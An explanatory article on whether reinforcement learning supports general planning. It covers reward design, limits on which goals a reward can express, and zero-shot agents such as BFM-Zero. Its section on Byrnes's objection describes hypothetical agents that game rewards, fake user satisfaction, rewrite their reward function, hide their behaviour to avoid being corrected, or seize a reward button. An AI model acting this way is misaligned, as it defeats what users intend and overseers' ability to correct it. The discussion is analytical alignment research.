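# Whether reinforcement learning supports general planning beyond specified tasks

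## How reinforcement learning chooses actions, and what it must be told

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a programmer writes a scoring rule and the system learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn a high total score. The field grew out of control theory and the psychology of animal learning. One well-known example is AlphaGo, which beat an 18-time world champion at the board game Go in 2016. The rules of Go determine who has won, but many of the tasks people would like a machine to plan, such as running a household or a research programme, have no rule that determines success. It is an open question how well a planner trained on scores can handle them.

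### States, actions, rewards and values

The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes how they interact. At each step the agent is in a *state* $s$, which informally means whatever information it has about the environment's current condition, and it takes an *action* $a$. The environment then makes a *transition* to a next state $s'$. The transition may be random, so a full description gives a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for each possible next state. The environment also returns a *reward*, a single number given by the reward function $R(s,a)$. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

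Outside board games and simulators, part of the state is usually hidden. A robot in a maze sees little beyond the corridor in front of it. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* that the same picture of a door may match many places. Each place may require a different action, so the agent needs a policy that uses its whole history of observations and actions. Computing the best such policy is infeasible for all but small problems, so practical systems approximate it.

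Training aims at the total reward over the long run, which can mean taking a loss now for a gain later. Totals over an endless run may be infinite, so the usual formula shrinks later rewards by a *discount* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount also determines how far ahead rewards matter to the agent. By Murphy's rule of thumb, a discount of $1 - 1/T$ gives a horizon of about $T$ steps. At ten steps a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ gives a horizon of about 20 steps, or two seconds, so an agent with that setting shouldn't be expected to plan hours ahead.

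The *value* of a state is the total the agent can expect from there on, given how it will act. Rewards come from the environment, but the agent has to estimate values, and Sutton and Barto call this estimation the most important component of nearly every method they cover. A relation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman makes it manageable. In words: for each action, add the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads; the state is worth the largest of these sums. In symbols, for the best possible policy,

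$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

The inner sum is an average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If the values of those states are already known, the equation reduces a question about the entire future to a question about one step.

### A cart on five squares

A cart can move one square left or right along a row of five squares. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching square 5 adds 10 and ends the run. For now, there is no discount ($\gamma = 1$). If the cart heads right from square 2, it needs three moves and its total reward is 10 − 3 = 7. If it first steps left to square 1, it needs five moves and its total is 5.

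The Bellman equation gives the same numbers by working backwards from the end, without tracing whole routes. Square 4 is worth −1 + 10 = 9, so square 3 is worth −1 + 9 = 8, square 2 is worth 7 and square 1 is worth 6. The choice at square 2 is then between going right, worth −1 + 8 = 7, and going left, worth −1 + 6 = 5.

| Square | Worth of moving right | Worth of moving left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 (the cart hits the wall and stays put) |
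| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 |

The table shows that the best policy is to go right from every square. This depends on the discount as well as on the squares. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, so both moves from square 2 score −1 and neither is better.

If every reward is set to zero, the list of transitions doesn't change. Moving right from square 2 still leads to square 3, and moving left still leads to square 1, so anyone can still work out where the cart will be after three moves right. But every square and every move now has a value of zero. As Sutton and Barto write, "Without rewards there could be no values". Even perfect knowledge of the transitions therefore gives no basis for ranking one action above another.

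The penalty for each move also gives the agent a goal, whether or not the designer thinks of it as one, so it has to be deleted too. If only the reward of 10 is removed, the best policy still heads for square 5, because the run ends there and the penalties stop. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) relays a colleague's similar story about an agent learning to navigate a room, where going out of bounds ended the run without a penalty. Negative rewards were plentiful and positive ones were hard to get, so the agent learned to end the run quickly.

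If the squares stay the same but the prize moves to square 1 instead, going left from square 2 is worth 9 and going right is worth 7. The same knowledge of the squares now supports the opposite choice. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) formally separates the environment from the task by making the transitions depend on the environment and giving the policy the task as an additional input. Zhu takes the reward function for each task as given, and concedes in a footnote that designing one is an engineering problem in its own right.

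This is a problem because the number has to be right. Suppose the cart's designer tries to help by adding a bonus of 3 points for every arrival on square 4. A round trip from square 4 to square 3 and back now loses 2 points and earns 3. With no time limit on the run, the cart can always earn more by making another round trip before finishing, so it never finishes. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding subgoals for this reason, since a chess program that earns points for captures might find a way to take pieces but lose the game. Irpan describes an actual experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to pick up a red block and stack it on a blue one. For the lifting stage, they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and one policy learned to raise that face by tipping the block over. Careful design can fix a reward like that one, but whether every goal has a correct reward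 function is a separate question.

### Learning with and without a model

So far, we knew the cart's transitions and rewards in advance and could calculate the values from them. But in the standard reinforcement learning setting, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the transition and reward functions are part of the environment and the agent has access to neither. It can only act and observe the results.

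*Model-free* methods learn values, or the policy itself, directly from this experience. A classic one, Q-learning, keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. After every move it shifts that number part of the way towards what the Bellman equation demands:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta \big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $\eta$ is the size of the shift. Suppose all the cart's numbers start at 0 and $\eta = 0.5$. The first move from square 4 to square 5 gives a net reward of 9, so the number for that move rises from 0 to 4.5. It rises to 6.75 the next time, then gradually approaches 9. Square 3 benefits only on a later run, when its update can use the higher number at square 4. The procedure never stores where a move leads.

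This method is simple but can be very slow. Irpan reports that Rainbow, a strong model-free system from 2017, needed about 18 million frames of each Atari game before its median score across 57 games matched human performance. That is about 83 hours of play per game, for games that most people pick up in minutes.

*Model-based* methods use a predictor of the next state and reward, which they typically learn from experience. Sutton and Barto show the benefit in a maze of 47 squares with a reward of 1 at the goal. Their agent, Dyna-Q, applies the Q-learning rule to every real step and records where each move led. Between real steps, it replays moves from this record and updates its numbers as though it had just made them again. Without these imagined moves, the agent took about 25 runs to settle on a near-optimal route. Five imagined moves per real step cut this to about five runs, and fifty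 cut it to three. As in the cart example, learning creeps back from the goal, and without imagined moves each run adds only about one square to the learned route. With fifty per step, the route extends almost back to the start by the end of the second run.

Planning with a wrong model can keep an agent from finding a better path. In another of their mazes, a shorter path opened up after 3,000 steps, but the ordinary Dyna-Q agent never switched to it. Its model contained no shortcut, so the more it planned, the less likely it was to step that way and find one.

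### Searching at the moment of action, or learning beforehand

A program can use its model when it needs to choose an action, or earlier. In *decision-time planning*, it tries out sequences of actions in the model from its current state, scores the results, takes the first action of the best sequence, and repeats the process in the next state. On square 2, the cart's planner would compare right-right-right with left-right-right-right-right and the other possibilities. In *background planning*, as in Dyna-Q, the program uses the model ahead of time to improve a policy, so that choosing an action takes little more than looking it up.

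Model-free methods choose actions faster than methods that simulate consequences, because they rely on cached values and need little computation at the moment of choice. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) points out that the time simulation takes is a difficulty for animals whose survival depends on quick decisions. A chess program may have minutes for a move, but even then it cannot examine every possible future, because the number of futures grows exponentially with the depth of the search.

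The strongest game programs combine the two approaches. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess and shogi, searches at every move with the help of a trained network. The network proposes promising moves, so the search considers fewer options, and estimates the likely outcome of a position, so the search doesn't have to look as far ahead. The search results then become training targets for the network. AlphaZero has the rules of the game, so its model is exact, which helps a great deal. Irpan cites a 2014 comparison on Atari games in which off-the-shelf tree search, using the game emulator itself as the model, easily outscored a trained model-free network. He grants that the comparison was unfair, since the network did no searching.

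Decision-time planning is especially useful when the goal is specified only after the world model has been learned. Murphy observes that a world model can be learned from data with no rewards in it, and that the search can then maximise whatever reward function somebody supplies. Suppose the prize in the cart example moves to square 1. A planner that has the list of transitions and the new reward turns left at once. Stored Q-values already combine the transitions with the old prize, so they continue to favour moving right until new experience overwrites them. The planner can therefore serve a new goal without retraining, but someone, or some other part of the system, still has to provide a way of scoring the futures that the model predicts.

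### Language-model agents and three open questions

The language models behind agents are trained in two main stages. First, a neural network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from an enormous body of text. Developers then refine the network, partly on worked examples and partly by reinforcement learning. In Murphy's formulation of this reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is zero until the answer is complete. Often a program computes the final reward, called a *verifiable reward*, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running unit tests on code. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, achieved excellent results on mathematics and coding benchmarks this way. It started from a strong base model, and its reward depended on the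 outcome, not on the quality of the intermediate reasoning. When no program can check the answer, developers use other graders, such as a model trained on human preferences. To turn the trained model into an agent, they connect it to a harness, software that passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

An agent made like this has been trained extensively on prediction and then on tasks with checkable answers. It is much harder to say whether that amounts to general planning than it was for the cart, whose objective was a number. Do planners trained on such numbers still work when the goal is vague, given late or never given?

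It is also unclear how learning to predict relates to planning. In the cart example, the list of transitions was separate from the choice of a move, but a large network may combine the two. Text is full of events, actions and consequences, and Zhu argues that next-token prediction on it can implicitly train both a model of what follows an action and a policy for choosing one. If so, a network might predict well but plan badly, or plan to some extent without a separate planner, and only experiments can determine which.

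Robots are a more demanding test than any board game because they have to act in a world that nobody has written down as a list of transitions. But a robot's task usually has a measurable end, such as an arm reaching a point, and Zhu notes that few trials in the physical world are easy to run and reset. An open-ended agent has to work out for itself what to do over a long time, without a fixed list of tasks. It is unclear whether we can learn anything about such agents from results with robots.

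## Which goals a reward function can express

The cart on five squares had a goal only because a designer supplied the reward numbers. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) examine Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. The hypothesis implies that even a goal as vague as a well-run household has a correct reward function, though nobody has found it yet. If the hypothesis is false, there are goals that no reward-maximising agent can pursue, however well it plans.

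### Whether almost any reward would do

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) suggests that an agent that learns to maximise almost any single reward, in a rich enough environment, will develop perception, memory, language, planning and eventually general intelligence. In one of its examples, a squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead its rivals. In another, an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help and build a corporation.

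The evidence in "Reward Is Enough" comes mostly from games. AlphaZero's only reward in Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, yet the program mastered openings, local fights and endgames, which researchers had earlier treated as separate problems. The paper grants that such examples are far narrower than the natural world, and it gives no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. It also argues that prediction alone couldn't be enough, because it provides no principle for selecting actions. A cart whose rewards are all zero likewise has no basis for choosing one action over another.

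Even if Silver and colleagues are right, an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would use its planning to collect pebbles. It might be able to plan almost anything, but someone who wants it to run a household needs a reward for that. Silver and colleagues describe a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, and they suggest in a footnote that a person could judge the cleanliness by occasional inspection. They think human feedback could provide a reward even when the goal is "I'll know it when I see it". For any particular goal, we still need to know whether a suitable reward exists and whether anyone can produce it.

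### Tasks that no reward expresses

To test the reward hypothesis, one needs a definition of a task that doesn't already mention reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through a reward function. The reward has to be *Markov*, which means that it depends on the present state and action (and perhaps the next state) but not on anything earlier. Alice can state her task in three ways:

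- A set of acceptable policies. Every policy in the set is fine and every other policy is not.
- An ordering of policies. Alice might call some great, some good and some terrible, and leave the rest unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions. For example, Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or else to reach a subgoal within twenty.

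A designer can specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories. A reward function expresses the task if the total rewards, counted from the starting state, match that specification. For a set of acceptable policies, all the acceptable policies must tie for the highest total, and every other policy must earn less. Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

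A cart on a circular track with two stations, A and B, is enough to show why. From either station, the cart can reach the other by going clockwise or anticlockwise. The designer wants the cart to keep going round and doesn't care which way, so always going clockwise and always going anticlockwise are both acceptable policies. The other two policies go clockwise from one station and anticlockwise from the other, so the cart shuttles back and forth along the same half of the track.

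Let the rewards at A be $w$ for clockwise and $x$ for anticlockwise, and let those at B be $y$ and $z$. The cart starts at A.

| From A | From B | What the cart does | Reward for each pair of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| clockwise | clockwise | circles | $w + \gamma y$ |
| anticlockwise | anticlockwise | circles | $x + \gamma z$ |
| clockwise | anticlockwise | shuttles | $w + \gamma z$ |
| anticlockwise | clockwise | shuttles | $x + \gamma y$ |

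The returns of the two circling policies add up to $w + x + \gamma(y + z)$, and so do the returns of the two shuttling policies. Suppose both circling policies achieve the maximum return, $M$. Then the shuttling policies' returns also add up to $2M$, and since neither can exceed $M$, both equal $M$. Any reward function that makes both circling policies optimal therefore makes both shuttling policies optimal too. Even if the circling policies needn't tie, no reward function can make both of them better than both shuttling policies, because their returns would then have a larger sum.

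A longer loop has the same problem. If always moving clockwise and always moving anticlockwise are both optimal, then both moves attain the maximum in the Bellman equation at every station, so any policy that mixes them is also optimal. A designer might settle for rewarding only clockwise moves, but that is a narrower task than the original.

Adding the cart's last move to its state solves the problem. The reward can then be 1 for repeating the last direction and 0 for reversing or for the first move. With a discount of 0.9, a circling cart earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 and a shuttling cart earns 0. Each reversal forgoes a reward of 1 that the cart cannot make up later. Bowling and colleagues credit this kind of repair to follow-up work by Abel's group in 2022.

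Adding history to the state becomes less practical as the goal depends on more of the past. With two possible moves at each step, remembering the last ten moves instead of one can multiply the number of states by 512, and some goals depend on the entire history. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one of their reasons for studying Markov rewards.

They also checked how common such tasks are. In small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time and tested whether a reward function could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed, and the share that could fell as the policies within a set became less alike. The failures therefore aren't confined to a few contrived examples. We can't infer from this how often a reward function would fail to express a real goal, because random sets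 of policies are not a sample of what people want.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives an efficient algorithm that takes a task and a complete description of a finite environment, and either returns a reward function that expresses the task or reports that none exists. The complete description matters because, as the paper also proves, a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. This is a worry for general planning, because people want to use a general planner in environments its designer never saw.

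### When a reward must exist

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences. For them, a goal is a ranking of histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. The ranking can belong to the agent or to a designer who observes more than the agent does. They prove that a matching Markov reward exists if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. The first four come from the theory of utility by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and fruit and chocolate can stand in for the histories:

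- Completeness: for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Liking an apple and a banana equally is allowed, but having no view is not.
- Transitivity: someone who ranks an apple above a banana and a banana above chocolate must rank the apple above the chocolate.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
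- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some weighting of the apple-or-chocolate coin makes the toss exactly as good as the banana.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference in their worth, by a factor that depends only on that step, but does nothing else to it.

The first four axioms already give every whole history a number, its utility $u$. One could then call each change in utility a reward, but working it out might require a memory of everything that had happened. The fifth axiom removes this requirement. If $t$ is one step and $h$ is the history that follows it, then

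$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Like the Bellman equation, this adds an immediate reward to a discounted remainder, although here the discount can differ from step to step.

The loop breaks the fifth axiom because the designer prefers each move to go in the same direction as the last. The ranking of the same two futures therefore reverses depending on the move before them, but a factor between 0 and 1 can only shrink a difference, not reverse it. A preference for steady earnings can break the axiom too. Suppose an agent earns 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to earn 0 or 1 more. If steadiness matters enough, it should choose the opposite of the first amount, so that the total is always 1. It can do that only if its state includes the first amount.

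Some goals violate axioms in ways that extra memory doesn't fix. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a hard limit can violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants as much income as possible with an average risk score of at most 1. Plan A earns 6 at a risk of 1, and plan B earns 10 at a risk of 2, so the firm has to choose A. Now suppose the firm tosses a fair coin each morning and leaves the taxi in the garage on tails, with no income and no risk. Plan A then averages 3 at a risk of 0.5, and plan B averages 5 at a risk of 1, which is within the limit, so the firm prefers B. No single reward reproduces both choices. The firm could subtract a penalty for risk instead, but it would have to decide how much income a unit of risk is worth, which its original goal doesn't specify.

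For vague goals, completeness looks like the least plausible of the five axioms. Somebody who asks for a well-run household hasn't compared every possible year of housekeeping with every other, and may have no preference between some of them. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that may not be comparable. They also discuss psychological evidence that people's choices depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern model, and reply that having a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. That is a reasonable answer to the psychologists, but the theorem still assumes that somebody can express the goal as a rational ranking, which is difficult when the goal is vague.

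### Letting users adjust the reward

A suitable reward can be hard to find even when it provably exists. Abel and colleagues give an example on a twelve-square grid with a goal, a fire and a floor so slippery that about a third of moves went sideways. They wanted the agent to learn either of two very cautious policies. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led a Q-learning agent to a slightly different policy, while a reward computed by their algorithm led it to one of the intended two. The algorithm needed the acceptable policies as input, though, so someone already had to know which actions were acceptable in every square.

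Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a way to get rewards for goals that nobody can specify exactly. They concede that the agents that mastered games never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones whose rewards seem ill-defined. Language models handle a broader range of problems, but they typically learn from people's judgements of answers that nobody has tried out, as when an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it. Silver and Sutton want *grounded* rewards, which measure an answer's consequences. For example, somebody could eat the cake and report whether it was tasty. Exam results, heart rates, profits and energy use could also serve as grounded rewards.

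Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network select and combine signals into a reward, because no single signal captures what a user wants. For "improve my fitness", the reward might be some function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might be the user's exam results. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and their answers would help retrain the network. The agent would maximise the network's reward while a second process adjusted that reward to increase user satisfaction, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning. If an agent began making far too many paperclips, signs of human concern would lead to a change in its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

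This is a sketch without experimental support. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post from August 2026, criticizes the sketch for not explaining which observations should become rewards or which should dominate when two conflict. Both authors have since founded companies. Silver started Ineffable Intelligence, according to *Era of Experience* (2026). Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, which Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes as an attempt to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

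### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes works on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to aim at what its designers intend. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with Silver and Sutton that reinforcement learning agents could become extremely capable, but argues that their plan wouldn't steer such an agent towards what the user meant.

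If the fitness reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could raise its score by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker or by forcing the user to exercise without end. A Spanish learner's agent could bribe the examiner. Adding user satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to extract or fake that satisfaction. These are all cases of reward hacking, and Byrnes thinks the adjustable network wouldn't prevent them. If a powerful agent would exploit every combination of a hundred signals that the network could choose, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help. To support the claim that every combination is exploitable, he gives examples and challenges others to write down one that isn't. This isn't a proof, but Silver and Sutton don't offer a combination that would meet the challenge.

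A correct reward might not be enough either. While planning, an agent relies on its learned estimate of value, because the actual reward arrives only after it acts. Inventive plans lead to situations unlike those in training, where the estimate can be wrong. The next reward usually corrects the estimate, but if the plan was to rewrite the reward function, the correction comes too late because the agent has already changed the function.

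Silver and Sutton's main answer, given in their original proposal, is that people can fix bad rewards by trial and error, much as they revise the goals they set for one another when somebody games them. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would adapt once it started to cause distress, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes accepts that trial and error works today. When a boat in a racing game goes in circles to collect points, its programmers change the reward and train it again. He expects this to stop working once an agent plans well enough to foresee the change and prevent it, for instance by hiding what it is doing. He largely exempts the language models of early 2025 from this concern, because most of their behaviour came from imitating human text.

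Sutton, who replied to Byrnes on X, may not share the premise that people should always steer AI. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant autonomy to advanced AI agents.

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives an example of why the reward is hard to write. A penalty for lying can apply only when somebody detects the lie, so in practice it is a penalty for getting caught. In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025), he suggests considering rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking as well as on its outward behaviour, as he believes some human social drives do. He doesn't claim to have a design that works.

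A commenter on Byrnes's original essay suggested that reward hacking might limit an agent's abilities as well as its alignment. An agent that earns its reward with impressive papers that don't work won't become a great scientist. Byrnes answered that a person could hold a reward button and press it only once the results were in, such as when the agent had made a billion dollars and the money was in the bank. This assumes the agent can learn from very infrequent rewards, and it works only until the agent can seize the button. But the person only has to recognise success eventually, without having a formula for it, just as someone with no idea how to make an umbrella can tell whether it keeps off the rain. Byrnes doesn't think the button would work for alignment research, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound. He expects the agent would learn to produce whatever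 convinced the person holding the button.

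## Agents that receive their goal only after training

An agent that trains on one reward learns to pursue that reward. When the prize on the five-square track moved from square 5 to square 1, the cart's stored values still favoured moving towards square 5. A household robot with this limitation would have to practise every new job from scratch. Researchers have therefore built agents that practise first and receive their goal afterwards.

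### One policy for many goals

A *goal-conditioned* policy takes both the state and a description of the goal as inputs. If the cart is on square 2, its policy would output "right" when the goal is square 5 and "left" when the goal is square 1. To train such a policy, a programmer can pick a random goal for each run and give a reward when the cart reaches it. Nearby goals often require the same moves, so a neural network trained this way may also work for combinations of state and goal that did not occur during training.

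If every goal is a place to reach, the agent can't accept an instruction such as "spend as little time as possible on square 3". *Zero-shot reinforcement learning* is meant to allow any reward function. The agent first explores without a task reward, then receives a reward function and must act well on it with almost no further computation. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) treats goal-reaching as the special case where the reward is positive in the goal state and zero everywhere else.

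### Separating the dynamics from the reward

The values that Q-learning learns combine where the agent will go with how much reward it will find there. An alternative is to store the predictions of where the agent will go separately.

For a given policy $\pi$, the *successor measure* $M^\pi$ records how much time the agent will spend in each state after taking an action, with later visits discounted. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, start counting from the next state:

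$$M^\pi(x \mid s,a) = \Pr(s_1 = x) + \gamma \Pr(s_2 = x) + \gamma^2 \Pr(s_3 = x) + \dots$$

Here $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$ are the states that the agent reaches after it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

The value of the action is the visits to each state multiplied by the reward for arriving there, summed over all states, or $Q = Mr$.

Suppose a cart moves along a chain of three states, from A to B to C, and stays at C once it gets there. Every further step counts as another visit to C. The policy is always "move right", and the discount is 0.5. Starting from A, the first step reaches B and counts as 1 visit. The second step reaches C and counts as 0.5, the third counts as 0.25, and so on, so the discounted visits to C total 1. The cart never returns to A, so the total for A is 0.

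| Starting state | Discounted visits to A | Discounted visits to B | Discounted visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If B now has a reward of 1, moving right from A is worth 1 × 1 = 1. If the reward is 3 on C instead, moving right is worth 3 × 1 = 3. With both rewards, it is worth 4. None of this needs retraining, because the visits don't depend on the rewards.

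The table covers only one policy, though, and a different policy may be better for a new reward. Suppose the cart can also stop at B and stay there. From A, the stopping policy makes 0, 2 and 0 discounted visits to the three states. With a reward of 1 on B, stopping is worth 2 and moving on is worth 1. With a reward of 3 on C, stopping is worth 0. A zero-shot agent therefore needs a family of policies, a successor measure for each, and a quick way to pick the right policy once it receives the reward.

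### From a reward to a task vector

A humanoid robot has far too many possible states and policies for a table. The forward-backward method, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, uses neural networks instead. Each policy $\pi_z$ has a label $z$, which is a list of numbers, and the method approximates its successor measure by

$$M^{\pi_z}(s' \mid s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

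The forward network $F$ summarises where the agent is heading if it takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi_z$. The backward network $B$ describes $s'$ as a destination. Both outputs are lists of the same length, which the formula multiplies entry by entry and sums. The last factor, $\rho(s')$, is the share of the training data in state $s'$.

Putting this into $Q = Mr$ gives

$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}[\,r(s)B(s)\,],$$

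where the expectation is an average over states in the training data. The *task vector* $z_r$ contains everything the agent will learn about the reward. To compute it, a program takes a large sample of stored states, works out the reward for each one, multiplies that reward by the state's backward description and averages the results.

In the chain, suppose a third of the data comes from each state, and let $B$ describe A, B and C as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The forward description of moving right from A is then (0, 3, 3), because a third of each entry must equal the number of visits to that state. A reward of 3 on C gives the task vector (0, 0, 1), and its product with the forward description is 3, as before. A reward of 1 on B gives the task vector (0, 1/3, 0), and the product is 1.

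Training must make the product of $F$ and $B$ predict visits correctly, and must make each policy $\pi_z$ choose the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. The program enforces the first condition with a variant of the Bellman equation, in which the visits from the current state are the next state plus the discounted visits from that next state. Given a reward, the agent computes $z_r$ and follows the policy $\pi_{z_r}$. Its score for each action, $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$, is then that policy's true value for the new reward. Because the policy already picks the highest-scoring action, it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. Touati and Ollivier proved that if both conditions hold exactly for every $z$, the agent acts optimally for any bounded reward. A forward-backward agent works out most of the consequences of its actions during training, whereas a planner that searches through a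 learned model does so when it has to act.

### A humanoid robot with a promptable policy

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The researchers trained one policy in simulation for about 192 million steps, or about 44 days of robot time at 50 decisions a second. The task vector had 256 numbers. The training data included 40 recordings of human movement, about 2.4 hours in all, with no labels for the people's goals.

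An operator can then instruct the robot in three ways. The operator can supply a reward function, which the formula above converts into a task vector. To request a pose, the operator uses the backward description of that pose as the task vector. To have the robot follow a recorded movement, a program keeps updating the vector with the descriptions of the next few poses.

Li and colleagues tested 24 reward functions in simulation, for behaviour such as sitting, walking sideways, turning, and raising the arms while moving. The robot could earn at most 1 per step in episodes of 500 steps. The version they could run on a real robot averaged 221.9, while an idealised version with full information and unchanging physics averaged 299.3. The practical version was about 26% worse on rewards, which are the most flexible way to give the robot a task, but only 2.5% worse at following movements and 10.7%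 worse at reaching poses. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gap on rewards partly to rewards that are zero in most states, which leave little room for small errors.

The same policy ran on the physical robot without further training, and the robot danced, walked, sat, crouched and moved between poses. Adding a reward for raised arms to one for walking backwards made it do both, as expected, since the task vector for a sum of rewards is the sum of their task vectors. When somebody dragged the robot to the ground, it got up and resumed its pose, although its only instruction was one fixed vector describing that pose. Over six recorded movements, its average tracking error was 1.14, compared with 0.80 in simulation with varied physics. Li and colleagues consider the gap of about 0.012 radians per joint acceptable, but it is an increase of 42%. Their real-world tests of poses and rewards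 were demonstrations on selected tasks, so we don't know how often the robot would succeed on an arbitrary request.

The robot also needed a lot of human guidance before anyone gave it a task. During training, one extra score favoured movements that resembled the human recordings, and six hand-written penalties discouraged things like slipping feet, jerky actions and joints near their limits. Removing the penalties barely changed the results in simulation, but it made the real robot highly unstable. BFM-Zero shows that a robot can perform a new task without practising it, provided the task consists of the kinds of movement its designers prepared it for.

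### Rewards that the agent cannot represent

A task vector of 256 numbers can't capture every possible reward over a robot's states. Suppose we shorten each description in the chain to a single number: 0 for A, and 1 for both B and C. A reward of +1 on B and −1 on C then gives a task vector of zero, the same as no reward, so the vector doesn't indicate that the agent should stop at B. Sikchi and colleagues describe this as a reward outside the *span* of the learned features, meaning that no weighted sum of the features reproduces it.

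Longer vectors help up to a point. When Li and colleagues varied the length, the average reward score rose from 214 with 32 numbers to 307 with 512, then fell to 252 with 1,024. But when they searched for better vectors on selected tasks, the longest version matched or beat the versions with 32 and 256 numbers. The agent had learned suitable policies, but the averaging formula hadn't produced the vectors that select them. Sikchi and colleagues found the same with four kinds of zero-shot agent on 64 simulated tasks. By trying different vectors in the environment, they improved performance by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes.

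Some goals can't be expressed as a reward of the usual kind, however long the vector that encodes it. Bagatella and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, where the goal is to use both actions equally often. If one action has a higher reward, the best policy always chooses it. If the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including those that use only one action. They modified the forward-backward method to learn randomised policies as well, and proved that, under ideal conditions, the learned family of policies contains a nearly optimal one for any goal that is a smooth function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. A person still has to specify that function, and the agent has to search the family for the policy.

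### Unfamiliar states and changed physics

The task vector is an average taken only over states in the data. If the cart had never reached C in training, a reward of 3 on C would add nothing to the vector, so it wouldn't affect the agent's behavior.

Agents can also fail when actions are missing from their training data. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) removed every leftward move from a set of maze data and asked agents to reach two separate targets. The standard forward-backward agent overestimated the value of unseen actions and reached neither target. A version that lowered the value of those actions reached both by combining parts of routes in the data. Jeen also found that as datasets became smaller or less varied, the standard agent's predicted values rose even though its actual returns were low.

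The successor measure also assumes that the world keeps working the same way. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, trained a forward-backward agent on grids in which the doors and walls moved between episodes. The agent couldn't tell which layout it was in, so it averaged the futures from all of them. If a door is on the left in one grid and on the right in another, the average predicts neither well. The resulting policy was suboptimal even in the layouts it had trained on. Bobrin and colleagues added a network that infers the current layout from a short run without rewards, and achieved up to twice the returns of earlier methods.

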